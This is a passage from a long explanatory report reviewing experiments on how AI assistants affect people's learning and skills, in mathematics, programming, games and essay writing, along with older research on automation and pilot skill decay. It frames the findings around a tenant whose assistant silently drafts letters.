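| Share of the errors the tenant finds | 25% | 10% |
| Errors the tenant finds | 5 | 2 |
| Letters sent with an error | 15 | 18 |

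Because the tenant's own skill has declined, the assistant seems to them more than twice as reliable as before, which gives them a reason to trust it more and check it even less.

Complaints from the landlord could interrupt this cycle, but only for errors that cause a noticeable problem. The tenant will learn that an appointment time was wrong if the plumber arrives when nobody is home, but may never learn that a letter gave the wrong date for the start of the fault. The tenant also cannot tell from their own corrections whether the assistant is making fewer mistakes or they are missing more. Someone else could test this by adding 20 known errors to a set of old letters and counting how many the tenant catches.

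## Experiments on learning with an AI assistant

In most experiments on AI and learning, people practise a task with an assistant and then take a test without it. Researchers compare their scores with those of people who practised alone. Some of these experiments found that the assistant lowered scores, some found no difference and some found that it raised them.

### Mathematics practice in a Turkish high school

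*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, reports one of the largest of these experiments. The experiment ran in autumn 2023, and the final version of the paper was published in 2025. Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students worked on practice problems and then took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and the practice and exam scores both counted towards the students' grades.

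The researchers assigned each class to one of three conditions for the practice period:

- Notes and textbook only.
- GPT Base, a chat window running GPT-4, which already had the current problem and an instruction to help the student solve it.
- GPT Tutor, the same chat window, but with the correct solution, the teachers' notes on common mistakes, and an instruction to give hints instead of the answer.

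The table shows the average score of the students without AI, and what the estimated effects of each assistant would make of it.

| | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% |
| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. The exam loss was 5.4 points out of 100, or about 0.2 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about four points. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127% and had no detectable effect on exam scores. The margin of error for its effect on exam scores is about 2.5 points, so the hints may have raised or lowered them slightly.

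The students' most common message to GPT Base was "What is the answer?" They didn't need to include the problem because the assistant already had it. When the researchers sent this message ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, GPT-4 answered correctly only 51% of the time. Students could therefore have done badly in the exam because GPT Base taught them wrong methods, or because they copied its answers without working anything out.

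To find out which, the researchers compared problems that GPT-4 usually got right with problems it often got wrong. Its logic errors sharply reduced students' practice scores but did not clearly affect their scores on the matching exam problems, though there was weak evidence that arithmetic errors carried over. The researchers concluded that copying was the main cause.

It is harder to tell why GPT Tutor avoided the loss, because it both gave hints instead of answers and had the correct solutions, which made its help more accurate. Students also took the exam right after practicing, and the study covers one school and a model that made far more mistakes than current ones.

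The students misjudged how the assistants had affected them. Those who used GPT Base didn't think they had learned less or done worse in the exam, and those who used GPT Tutor thought they had done better when they hadn't.

### Answers that are always right

The harm also occurred without GPT-4's mistakes in the three experiments of *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. The researchers gave the assistant, GPT-5, each problem together with its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and get the correct answer.

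The participants were US adults recruited online. In the first experiment, they worked on 12 fraction problems, with or without the assistant. The assistant then disappeared without warning, and everyone worked on three more problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers. The second experiment also used fractions, and the third used practice reading questions for the SAT, a US college admissions test. The table shows the results on the last three problems.

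| | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | *d* | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment (305 people) | 57% | 74% | −0.45 | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment (585 people) | 71% | 77% | −0.20 | 10% | 7% |
| Reading (168 people) | 76% | 89% | −0.42 | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment had a flaw in how it screened participants. To remove people who couldn't do basic fractions, the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the assistant could pass by copying its answers. The researchers kept 185 of the 191 people in the AI group and only 120 of the 163 in the other group, so the other group had lost more of its weakest members before the comparison.

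In the second experiment, everyone first solved three easy problems without help, and the researchers used the results to decide whom to exclude. This removed similar shares of the two groups, about 12% and 13%. The group without AI also had a side panel of worked examples, which the researchers removed before the last three problems so that both groups lost help at the same point. The gap in solved problems was 6 percentage points, down from 17 in the first experiment, and the gap in skipped problems was small enough to be due to chance. The second experiment gives the more reliable estimate for fractions.

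A skipped problem counted as unsolved, so the lower scores could have come from giving up or from making mistakes. Both seem to have contributed. People who had used AI solved about 71%, 79% and 83% of the problems they attempted in the three experiments, compared with 83%, 83% and 90% for people who had not.

The researchers suggest that people give up because getting answers in seconds makes their own work feel slow, and because they miss the chance to find out what they can do. The experiments did not test either explanation. Participants also had little reason to persist, since they earned the same whether they solved the problems or skipped them.

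In the second experiment, 61% of the people with the assistant said they had used it mainly to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who said they had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, and the 12% who said they had not used it solved 89%. Because the researchers did not assign people to ask for hints or answers, these results do not establish that asking for hints protects learning.

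The people who ignored the assistant had practised without AI, just like the comparison group, yet their solve rate on the final problems was 12 percentage points higher. Their practice can't easily explain the difference, so they were probably already more able or motivated, even though the groups had scored about the same on the three easy problems. People who asked for hints and people who asked for answers may also have differed beforehand.

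### Programmers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested 52 programmers, more than half of whom had at least seven years' experience. None had used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at the same time. They had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with it. Everyone could search the web, and half also had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could see their code and write the complete solution.

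The programmers who had used AI scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz straight afterwards (*d* = 0.74). That is about 15% of the marks, although Shen and Tamkin report 17%. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing messages to the assistant.

The programmers without AI made a median of three errors while working, compared with one for those with AI. Many of their errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works, and they had to find the cause themselves. The gap in quiz scores was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think that meeting and fixing errors helped the group without AI learn, which fits the idea that people lose something useful when an assistant prevents their mistakes. But the group without AI also wrote more of the code, so the errors may not fully explain the difference.

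The researchers watched the screen recordings and sorted the people who had used AI into six patterns.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find or check errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
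| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The last two rows suggest that people who are given finished code can still learn from it, as they can from a worked example. But the groups are very small, and better programmers may have chosen to ask better questions. People who typed out the assistant's code by hand scored about the same as people who pasted it.

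Shen and Tamkin also suggest that composing a request can teach people about the task. In the recordings, some programmers reread the instructions and rewrote their messages before sending them, and one message took six minutes. If composing requests does teach people, a tool that needs no carefully written request would leave them knowing even less. The study did not test that idea. But writing many requests was clearly not enough, since the people who kept asking the assistant to fix their errors had the lowest scores.

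The researchers told participants to finish as fast as they could and paid everyone a flat $150. Participants therefore had a reason to let the assistant do the work but no reason to remember how the Trio library works. Someone who needed the library for their job might have used the assistant differently.

### Logic puzzles and board games

Two studies varied the help people got with logic puzzles, in which they used written clues to put six objects in order. People worked alone, then for 20 minutes with or without help, then alone again. The "AI" was a button that revealed the positions of some of the objects. It was always right, but using it lost people part of a point.

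In *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026) assigned 132 people to no help, a button that revealed one object, or a button that revealed three. People with the three-object button did better than those without help while they had it and, on average, no worse afterwards. People with the one-object button did no better while they had it and seemed to do slightly worse afterwards, though that difference could be due to chance.

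The people who relied on the button most did perform worse. Those who asked for help on more than 40% of the puzzles later placed 4.15 of the six objects correctly, compared with 4.99 for people with similar starting scores who had never asked. They also took 116 seconds per puzzle instead of 78. Lighter users did about as well as matched people who had never asked. The matching accounted for initial skill but not for how much people wanted to improve.

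A second experiment dealt with part of this problem by randomly assigning the number of points deducted for using help. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) gave 124 people either no help, help with a deduction of 0.1 points per click, or help with a deduction of 0.18 points. The 0.1-point group clicked about twice as often as the 0.18-point group, although the evidence for that difference is weak. When everyone worked alone again, the three groups were equally accurate, but the 0.1-point group took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 87 for the 0.18-point group and 92 for the group that had no help.

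In the researchers' statistical model, people improved more if they had spent a larger share of their time working before they asked for help. The number of times they asked made no clear difference. As in the other studies, people chose how long to work alone. Of the 82 people who could buy help, 33 never did, which is one reason to be careful about applying these results to assistants that charge nothing per question.

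*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, the study behind the disc scores described earlier, recorded what people typed while playing Othello with GPT-5.5 as a coach. Unlike clicking a button, typing required them to put their requests into words. GPT-5.5 had access to the board and the best next move, and would give that move to anyone who asked.

Players with the coach finished their assisted game with 27.3 discs on average, compared with 21.5 for a group that played without AI. In two later games without help, the coached players held 0.25 more discs per game than the other group (95% confidence interval −0.58 to 1.09). The study therefore found neither a loss nor a gain, on average, in how well people played on their own.

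The average hides a difference in how people talked to the coach. The table shows how two habits correlated with scores.

| Habit | Correlation with assisted score | Correlation with later unassisted score |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for a move | +0.38 | −0.22 |
| Thinking aloud | −0.05 | +0.36 |

One player typed "where?!" and then "now?" four times. The coach correctly took each message as a request for a move and named one. The conversation lasted 68 seconds. The player narrowly won, with 33 of the 64 discs, and then averaged 24 discs playing alone. Another player explained the reason for each move they were considering. One explanation showed that they didn't know discs could be captured diagonally, so the coach corrected the mistake. That player later averaged 36 discs alone, tying for the best result in the study.

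The researchers picked these two as extreme cases, and players who think aloud may simply pay more attention to the board. But in the second conversation, the coach could correct the player's misunderstanding only because the player had written it down, and a very short request would not have revealed it.

The researchers also rewrote real messages and sent them to the assistant again, leaving the rest of each conversation unchanged. The assistant gave more direct answers when messages asked directly for the next move, and more description of the board when they asked about the previous move. So the wording of a request changes the help a person gets, but the replays can't show whether that affects what people learn.

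All the players had passed a prompt-writing test before the game, and those with the coach had to send it at least five messages. People who write worse prompts, or who ask one question and leave, may learn more or less than these players.

### Mathematics homework after ChatGPT

Each of these experiments lasted a few hours at most for any one person. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* covers a much longer period, using records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. It compares word problems, which students can copy into a chatbot in seconds, with graph problems, which were much harder to hand to a chatbot because students have to read a plot and move parts of it on the screen.

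After ChatGPT's release, college students spent less and less time learning to solve word problems relative to graph problems. The drop reached 27% after eleven quarters. The drop was 31% among high school students and 9% among middle school students. Ten- and eleven-year-olds, who probably had less freedom to use AI, showed no detectable change.

The researchers then looked at a separate set of college placement tests. In tests with a supervisor, the odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems over the same period. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. For a student who would previously have had a 70% chance of answering correctly, the change is

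0.75 × (0.70 / 0.30) = 1.75, which is a 64% chance.

The 95% confidence interval for the drop in odds is 2% to 44%, so the same student's chance could be anywhere from about 57% to just under 70%. In unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%, presumably because students used AI during the test.

The researchers argue that only AI use explains why the scores moved in opposite directions. AI use during unsupervised tests is the obvious explanation for the rise, but the fall could have a separate cause. If students had become worse at reading since 2022, for example, they would also do worse on word problems under supervision. The researchers did not observe anyone using AI, and the records of study time and the placement tests come from different students. Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS, and the fifth has interned there.

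The results fit what Bastani and colleagues found in their experiment, and they suggest that the effect is not limited to students whom researchers gave a chatbot. The results are weaker evidence about the size of the loss.

### Where people kept what they gained

The best-known evidence against a loss of skill comes from customer support. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that workers resolved 15% more issues on average when an AI system suggested replies to customers. The system had learned from successful conversations, so its suggestions passed on the habits of the most skilled workers to newer ones.

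The system sometimes stopped working unexpectedly, which let the researchers see how people did their jobs without it. During these outages, workers who had been using the system still outperformed those who had never used it, according to NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI*. If the system had only been doing the work for them, they should have lost their advantage when it failed.

These workers had some advantages over a student who types "What is the answer?" They dealt with similar problems every day, had to read a suggestion before using it, and could see whether it satisfied the customer. The suggestions may have acted like a long series of worked examples. But NBER describes the workers as having learned and retained answers, which is a narrower skill than handling an unfamiliar complaint. Workers who had the system may also have differed from those who never had it.

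Fan describes a randomized trial by Contractor and Reyes (2026) in which 211 people took supervised tests. When tested later without an assistant, people who had been given access to one scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than those who had never had it. Most of the gain remained a week later. People who had asked the assistant to explain concepts gained the most, while those who had it generate text lost their gains once they no longer had access. Participants in this trial also chose how to use the assistant.

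In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) randomly assigned 274 people to no help, help written by human tutors or help written by ChatGPT while they worked on algebra or statistics. Only the people with ChatGPT's help learned significantly more than those with no help. The difference between ChatGPT and the human tutors was not significant, but this does not show that the two are equally good.

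The largest gain came in a trial of 968 people by Kumar and colleagues (2026), which Fan also describes. Participants practised responding to others with empathy, and the AI only assessed their attempts and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most of the measures. Feedback doesn't always help this much. In another trial, novices often didn't act on prompts that only asked them to reflect.

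A meta-analysis of AI in mathematics education found an average benefit of *g* = 0.42 (95% credible interval 0.13 to 0.72), but also signs that studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished. In a separate review of 56 studies, only 21% had enough participants to meet minimum standards. According to Fan, reviews that separate performance with AI from performance without it find a short-term boost and uncertain effects afterwards.

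The positive and negative trials tested different kinds of assistance, so their results don't cancel out. Assistants in the positive trials gave explanations, assessment or hints, which left people with work to do, while those in the trials that found the most harm would supply a complete answer immediately. But access to answers did not always cause harm. The Othello players could ask for every move and did no worse on average, and the people who could reveal half of a puzzle also did no worse.

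### How being given an answer differs from silent repair

A tenant who types "email landlord heating" and receives a finished letter has skipped the writing, much as a student who types "What is the answer?" has skipped the mathematics. If the tenant is still learning to write letters, the Turkish exam results are a reason for concern, but that concern applies to any finished letter, including one with a note listing the assistant's assumptions. None of these experiments compared the same answer with and without such a note.

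The assistants in the experiments also had very little to guess.

| Study | What the assistant had before the user typed | A request that was enough |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | The problem | "What is the answer?" |
| *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* | The problem and its solution | "answer?" |
| Shen and Tamkin | The instructions and the user's code | "complete get_user_data" |
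| *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* | The board and the best move | "now?" |

These requests are as short as the tenant's, but the details they left out were on the user's screen. Students who had to state the whole mathematics problem would only have copied it from the page, which is poor practice in working out what a reader needs to know. The details missing from the tenant's request are not on any screen, and deciding which to mention is part of the skill.

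Another limit is that most of the experiments tested people within minutes of taking the AI away. Some of the loss may come from the sudden change and disappear by the next day. The loss could also grow, since the disadvantage of rereading in Roediger and Karpicke's experiment appeared only after a week.

The few delayed tests gave conflicting results. Contractor and Reyes found that most of the benefit lasted a week. Fan describes a trial of 120 people by Barcaui (2025), in which those who had studied with unrestricted access to a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later than those who had studied without it.

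Nearly all of these tests measured task skill. Shen and Tamkin's questions about finding errors come close to measuring self-correction, but the errors were in code the programmers had not written. No study tested whether people had become worse at stating what they wanted. The Othello researchers scored everyone's prompt-writing before the first game to decide who could take part, but didn't repeat the test afterwards.

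## Experiments on writing with an AI assistant

People often find out what they want to say by trying to say it. A tenant writing to complain about cold radiators may mention two ignored phone calls and realize that they want money off the rent as well as a repair. If an assistant turns "email landlord heating" into a polite request for a repair, it supplies both the aim and the words. The tenant may read the letter, find nothing wrong with it and never think of asking for money off the rent. In most of the mathematics and programming experiments, by contrast, the exercise set the goal.

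Linda Flower and John Hayes asked people to think aloud as they wrote. In their 1981 theory, writers set goals as they go, and sometimes replace their main goal because of something they learned while writing. Carl Bereiter and Marlene Scardamalia argued in 1987 that not everyone writes this way. In what they called knowledge telling, beginners tend to put down whatever the topic brings to mind until they run out. In what they called knowledge transforming, more expert writers go back and forth between what they think and how to put it to a reader, and a problem with one can change the other.

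An assistant can therefore prevent a discovery only if the person would have made it without the assistant. A tenant who would have written three stiff sentences about the radiators loses less than one who would have worked through the whole argument. Someone who knows exactly what they mean but struggles to write it down, as some people with dyslexia do, may lose very little. A finished draft can also prompt a discovery, such as when the tenant reads "I would be grateful for a repair" and notices that they don't feel grateful.

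### Learning style from a finished text

*Coach not crutch* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) found that people can learn to write better from AI-written text. In one experiment, 2,238 adults rewrote a bad cover letter and then had a short lesson on five principles of professional writing, such as using fewer words. The researchers randomly assigned them to rewrite a second letter with an AI tool, rewrite it alone, or skip the practice. The tool showed the original letter next to a new version that followed the five principles. Everyone then rewrote another letter without AI.

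People who had practised with the AI tool wrote better letters than those who had practised alone (*d* = 0.38), although they pressed about a quarter as many keys during practice. The gap was about the same a day later (*d* = 0.41). By then, people who had practised alone did no better than those who had not practised at all. When the researchers described the experiment to 150 other people, about 65% expected practising alone to teach more than practising with AI.

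A later experiment with 2,003 people tested whether the examples explained the gain. Some participants only looked at a letter the AI had rewritten and couldn't edit it. They later outscored people who had practised alone by 0.37 standard deviations, compared with 0.34 for people who had used the tool. Reading one good example seems to have taught them as much as working with the assistant, which fits the research on worked examples.

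The tool produced a better letter without listing its changes, as silent repair does. But unlike a tenant who types three words, participants could compare the two versions and had learned in the lesson what to look for.

The scoring also gave an advantage to people who copied the tool's style, because a language model, GPT-4o, marked the letters on the same five principles that the lesson taught and the tool applied. When people read pairs of letters and chose which applicant to interview, they picked the AI group's letters 54% of the time and letters by people who had practised alone 50% of the time. In a third experiment, practice with AI led to higher marks than feedback from professional editors (*d* = 0.20), but readers picked letters from the two groups equally often.

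The letters that participants rewrote already contained the applicant's experience and reasons for applying, so participants learned to shorten and lay out a message that someone else had decided on. A tenant could learn to do the same with complaint letters from an assistant's drafts without getting better at deciding what to complain about.

### Learning a subject by writing about it

Teachers also set essays so that students will learn the subject. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay of about 500 words on it. They randomly assigned each student to a room where AI was allowed or one where it wasn't. All the students then took a short test without AI. About a week later, with no warning, they took a longer test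 and wrote another essay on the same topic, again without AI.

| Advantage of students who had access to AI | First session | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge test, in percentage points | 7.2 | 3.9 |
| Knowledge test, in standard deviations | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Essay quality, in standard deviations | 0.34 (written with AI) | 0.24 (written without AI) |

These figures come from the October 2026 version of the paper and differ slightly from the 0.27 in Aysa Fan's overview. About three-quarters of the test gain lasted when measured in standard deviations, but only about half when measured in percentage points, because scores varied less on the longer test. Both of the later gains fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The first test may also overstate the benefit, because some students broke its rules, more of them in the AI group. Contractor and Reyes estimate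 that the violations account for about a fifth of the first gain. They recorded none in the second session.

Both groups worked for about the same time, but students with AI spent less of it writing and more of it reading and searching. That is good for someone who wants to understand carbon capture, but it may be bad for someone who wants to learn to write. The second essay can't show whether students' writing skills suffered, because a student who remembers more about a topic will write a better essay on it.

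Markers gave the essays separate scores on five criteria. When students could use AI, the largest gain was in organization and structure (0.31 standard deviations). A week later, that gain was the smallest of the five (0.15), and the largest was in the use of evidence and examples (0.35). Students may have kept the facts but not the structure that ChatGPT had helped to provide, although the differences between the scores are small enough to be due to chance.

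A research assistant also read the students' conversations with ChatGPT and sorted the students by how they had used it. The table compares each group, in standard deviations, with students who had no access.

| What ChatGPT did | Share of users | First essay, with AI | Second essay, without AI | Second test, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked with the student, mostly by explaining | 61% | +0.09 | +0.23 | +0.24 |
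| Both | 27% | +0.89 | +0.25 | +0.28 |
| Did the work for the student | 9% | +1.50 | −0.14 | −0.24 |

The bottom row shows the students mentioned earlier, who had AI generate their text and then lost their gains. They wrote by far the best first essays, but the group had only about six students. The middle row is also a reason for caution, because those students had ChatGPT write some of their text and later did about as well as students who had mainly asked for explanations.

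Other experiments gave people the same AI tool but randomly varied how they were steered to use it, for instance by making some of them take notes. Contractor and Reyes found six such experiments. In four, steering people away from handing the work to the AI raised their later test scores. Contractor and Reyes also combined 14 earlier experiments, in subjects from mathematics to medicine, and found that AI tools raised people's scores without AI help by an average of 0.19 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). Many of those tools were customized for learning, so the average may not apply to an ordinary assistant.

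One study they describe, by Autor and colleagues (2026), comes closer to writing at work. After using an AI drafting assistant, senior patent lawyers did better when they worked without help, but junior ones did not. Research on worked examples would suggest the opposite, since beginners usually gain most from seeing finished work. Perhaps the senior lawyers could tell which parts of a draft were worth copying.

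### Better essays without more knowledge

*Beware of Metacognitive Laziness* (Fan, Tang and colleagues, 2024) found gains from ChatGPT in students' essays but not in their knowledge. The 117 university students spent two hours reading about education and AI and writing an essay in English, their second language. They then had an hour to revise it. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone, with ChatGPT, with a human writing expert on chat, or with tools that gave feedback on things like spelling and structure. ChatGPT had been instructed to give advice and not write the essay.

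Students with ChatGPT improved their essays by about two marks more than each of the other groups, including the group with the human expert. Some got ChatGPT to write example sentences and pasted them in. On later tests about AI in education and AI in healthcare, the four groups' scores did not differ detectably.

This doesn't contradict the gain that Contractor and Reyes found. With 35 students in the ChatGPT group and 30 working alone, the margin of error for the difference between the groups is roughly half a standard deviation, so the study could easily have missed a gain of 0.28 standard deviations. Everyone had also done two hours of reading and writing before ChatGPT became available, so ChatGPT had less left to explain.

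The "metacognitive laziness" in the title means leaving the AI to plan, check and judge one's work. The students with ChatGPT planned and monitored their work about as often as those who revised alone, and looked at the instructions and marking criteria more often, so Aysa Fan's overview goes too far in describing the result as reduced self-monitoring. The difference was in the order of their actions. After changing or evaluating their text, students with ChatGPT tended to go back to it, while students working alone more often went to the reading or the instructions.

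Fan and colleagues inferred all of this from clicks, page views and typing. A student who asks ChatGPT whether a paragraph meets the criteria may be checking their own work or leaving the checking to ChatGPT, and the clicks look the same either way. The researchers acknowledge that they had no specific measure of metacognitive laziness. They also didn't give students a new draft to correct alone, which would have tested self-correction.

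### Brain activity and memory for the essay

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) is the most widely discussed warning about AI and writing. Each of 54 participants wrote three short essays, in separate sessions, on questions such as "Is a perfect society possible or even desirable?" One group of 18 used ChatGPT, another used a search engine, and a third used no tools. Participants wore caps that recorded their brains' electrical activity.

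Connectivity measures how closely the signals from different parts of the brain are linked. It was strongest in the group without tools and weakest in the ChatGPT group. Weaker connectivity during a task doesn't show that someone has lost an ability. In Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, Kosmyna said that more connectivity can mean deeper engagement, but also inefficient thinking or overload, so it is not necessarily good or bad.

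After each session, the researchers asked participants to quote a sentence from the essay they had just written. The table shows how many of the 18 people in each group did so correctly.

| | ChatGPT | Search engine | No tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| First essay | 0 | 15 | 16 |
| Second essay | 14 | 16 | 16 |
| Third essay | 12 | 16 | 16 |

The result in the first row made headlines, but most of the gap disappeared once people expected the question. People in the ChatGPT group could evidently remember their essays when they had a reason to. Quoting is also a poor test of learning to write, since a person can remember an essay's argument without remembering any of its sentences.

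In a fourth session, 18 of the participants switched between using ChatGPT and using no tools. Those who gave up ChatGPT had lower connectivity than the no-tools group had reached in its later sessions, which Kosmyna and colleagues treat as a sign that earlier reliance on AI had left them less engaged. But their connectivity was higher than the no-tools group's had been in its first session. That is arguably the fairer comparison, because they were also writing without tools for the first time in the study. Human teachers and an AI judge both gave their essays high scores.

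When they switched tools, participants also chose from topics they had already written about, so they were partly repeating themselves. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in a *Comment on* the study, point out that it had no comparison group that kept the same tool and returned to a familiar topic. Such a group would have shown how much of the change came from repetition. They also found that two passages in the paper give opposite results for quoting in the fourth session.

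Stanković and colleagues also object to the statistics. They calculate that the design needed about 159 participants to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. The researchers ran up to 1,000 tests on the links between electrodes. At the usual 5% threshold, 1,000 tests would produce about 50 "significant" results by chance alone, and Stanković and colleagues could not establish whether the researchers had corrected for this consistently.

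### Whose ideas end up in the text

If an assistant supplies the intention as well as the words, its users should make similar points. That seems to have happened in the brain study, where essays by people without tools differed more from one another than essays within the other groups did. By the third session, people with ChatGPT mostly pasted its text with little editing, and their essays were close to its standard answer to the question.

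When these people wrote alone in the fourth session, they also reused phrases from their earlier ChatGPT essays. People repeat themselves when they return to an old topic, but some of these phrases had probably come from ChatGPT. The researchers didn't test whether people had also adopted its opinions.

Contractor and Reyes found no such convergence. Essays by students with access to AI were no more alike than essays by students without it. But all the students on a topic had the same introductory article and answered narrow questions, such as which of three named barriers to carbon capture matters most, so the two groups' essays were bound to be similar. A question about whether a perfect society is desirable leaves the writer far more to decide, so an assistant can make more of the decisions for the writer.

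In the brain study, people who used ChatGPT were also less likely to say their first essay was entirely their own. Nine of the 18 with ChatGPT said so, compared with 16 of the 18 without tools. Stanković and colleagues note that people may simply have been reporting accurately who wrote what.

### Why the results disagree

The studies had people practise different things and then tested different abilities.

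| Study | What people practised | What the researchers tested later | When | Result for people who had used AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lira and colleagues | Rewriting a supplied letter | Rewriting another supplied letter | Minutes and a day later | Better |
| Contractor and Reyes | Learning a topic and writing about it | Knowledge of the topic, and another essay on it | Minutes and a week later for knowledge, a week later for the essay | Better at first, probably better a week later |
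| Fan and colleagues | Revising their own essay | Knowledge of the topic and a related one | Within a day | No detectable difference |
| Kosmyna and colleagues | Writing short opinion essays | Quoting the essay, and a fourth essay on an old topic | Minutes later for quoting, a later session for the essay | Worse at quoting, high scores for the fourth essay |

These differences explain most of the disagreement. People who see good examples of a style can pick it up, and students who spend more of their time reading can learn more about a subject, even if both groups remember little of the wording an assistant gave them. Timing explains less of the disagreement. The gains in style were still there after a day and the gains in knowledge shrank over a week, but no study followed the same writing skill for months.

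None of the four studies tested whether people get worse at working out what they want to say, which is the loss the tenant might suffer. The researchers supplied the content for the cover letters and a question for the essays. The closest test was the fourth session of the brain study, in which people who had used ChatGPT had to make an argument alone, but on a topic they had already written about with its help. To test for this loss, researchers would have to give people only a situation, such as a cold flat and two ignored phone calls, and let them decide what the letter is for.

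The order of work may matter more than whether people use AI at all. In the brain study, connectivity rose when people who had written alone switched to ChatGPT. The Hechinger Report took this as support for delaying AI until people have done some thinking and drafting. The idea is reasonable, because a tenant may discover while drafting a letter that they want money off the rent. But the rise in connectivity is weak evidence for the idea, since the study measured it in a small group rewriting old essays and didn't show that anyone became a better writer. Lira and colleagues cite stronger support from earlier research, in which people learned more by trying a task before using AI than by using AI first.

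## Skill decay in trained people, and which losses matter

A paralegal who has drafted letters by hand for fifteen years already has the skill, but it may fade once an assistant does the drafting. Engineers and psychologists studied this problem in factories and cockpits long before chatbots existed.

### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge describes industrial plants where computers had taken over routine control from human operators. She writes that designers automated whatever they could and left the operators with the rest, which meant watching the automatic system and taking over when something went wrong. But the operators had practiced for taking over by doing the routine work that was now automated.

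An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overcorrects and makes it swing above and below the target. An experienced operator who has only monitored the process for several years may have become inexperienced again. When they do have to take over, something is usually wrong with the plant, which makes it harder to control.

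Bainbridge expected thinking skills to suffer too. People recall knowledge more easily if they use it often, and they develop this kind of knowledge only by acting on it and seeing what happens. The automated plants of the early 1980s still had operators who had learned to run them by hand, but Bainbridge warned that later generations of operators would not have those skills.

Watching the system is a poor way to practice a skill. When almost nothing happens on a display, even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on it for more than about half an hour. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

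Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is too big to control. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. An AI that silently repairs a tenant's requests could hide a decline in them in the same way, because the letters would stay good.

The comparison is limited because an operator may have only seconds to act, while a tenant can spend an evening on a letter. Bainbridge accepted that people without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. *Ironies of Automation* also relies on reasoning and scattered studies, and didn't test operators before and after automation.

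### What airline pilots kept

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, most of them in highly automated aircraft. The researchers switched off different parts of the automation and counted the errors that mattered for the flight.

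The pilots' hand-eye skills (reading the instruments and moving the controls) held up fairly well. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised with both the autopilot and its on-screen guidance off. Even so, when the pilots flew an arrival that way, they left the assigned course once in 48 chances and the assigned altitude five times. The main exception was speed control after an abandoned landing, when pilots strayed from the assigned speed 12 of 32 times in one of the hand-flown conditions.

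The pilots had more trouble working out where they were and what came next, which a flight computer normally does for them. None of them had practised this recently.

| Task without the flight computer | Pilots who made a significant error |
|---|---|
| Tune the navigation radio | 1 of 16 |
| Set the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Identify the point for abandoning the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Fly the published heading afterwards | 6 of 16 |

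Nearly all the pilots could still operate the old radio equipment. The serious errors came from not checking the chart, not keeping track of the aircraft's position, or not planning the next step. Only one pilot completed the exercise without any such error.

The researchers also gave each pilot faulty instruments and disabled the system that would have warned them. When the altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but only 11 checked it against the other altimeters in the cockpit, and 12 strayed from their altitude.

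Nobody had tested these pilots earlier in their careers, so Casner and colleagues could not measure how much skill each had lost. Some may never have been good at finding a faulty altimeter without a warning. But the pattern matches a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch and colleagues, who trained pilots to a good standard and retested them after four months without flying. Their hand-eye skills had lasted, but their cognitive skills had deteriorated significantly.

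This difference matters for intent inference because an assistant that guesses what a tenant wants takes over the thinking. The tenant still types, reads and presses send, but no longer decides what the landlord needs to know. Making that decision is closer to tracking an aircraft's position than to keeping the aircraft level.

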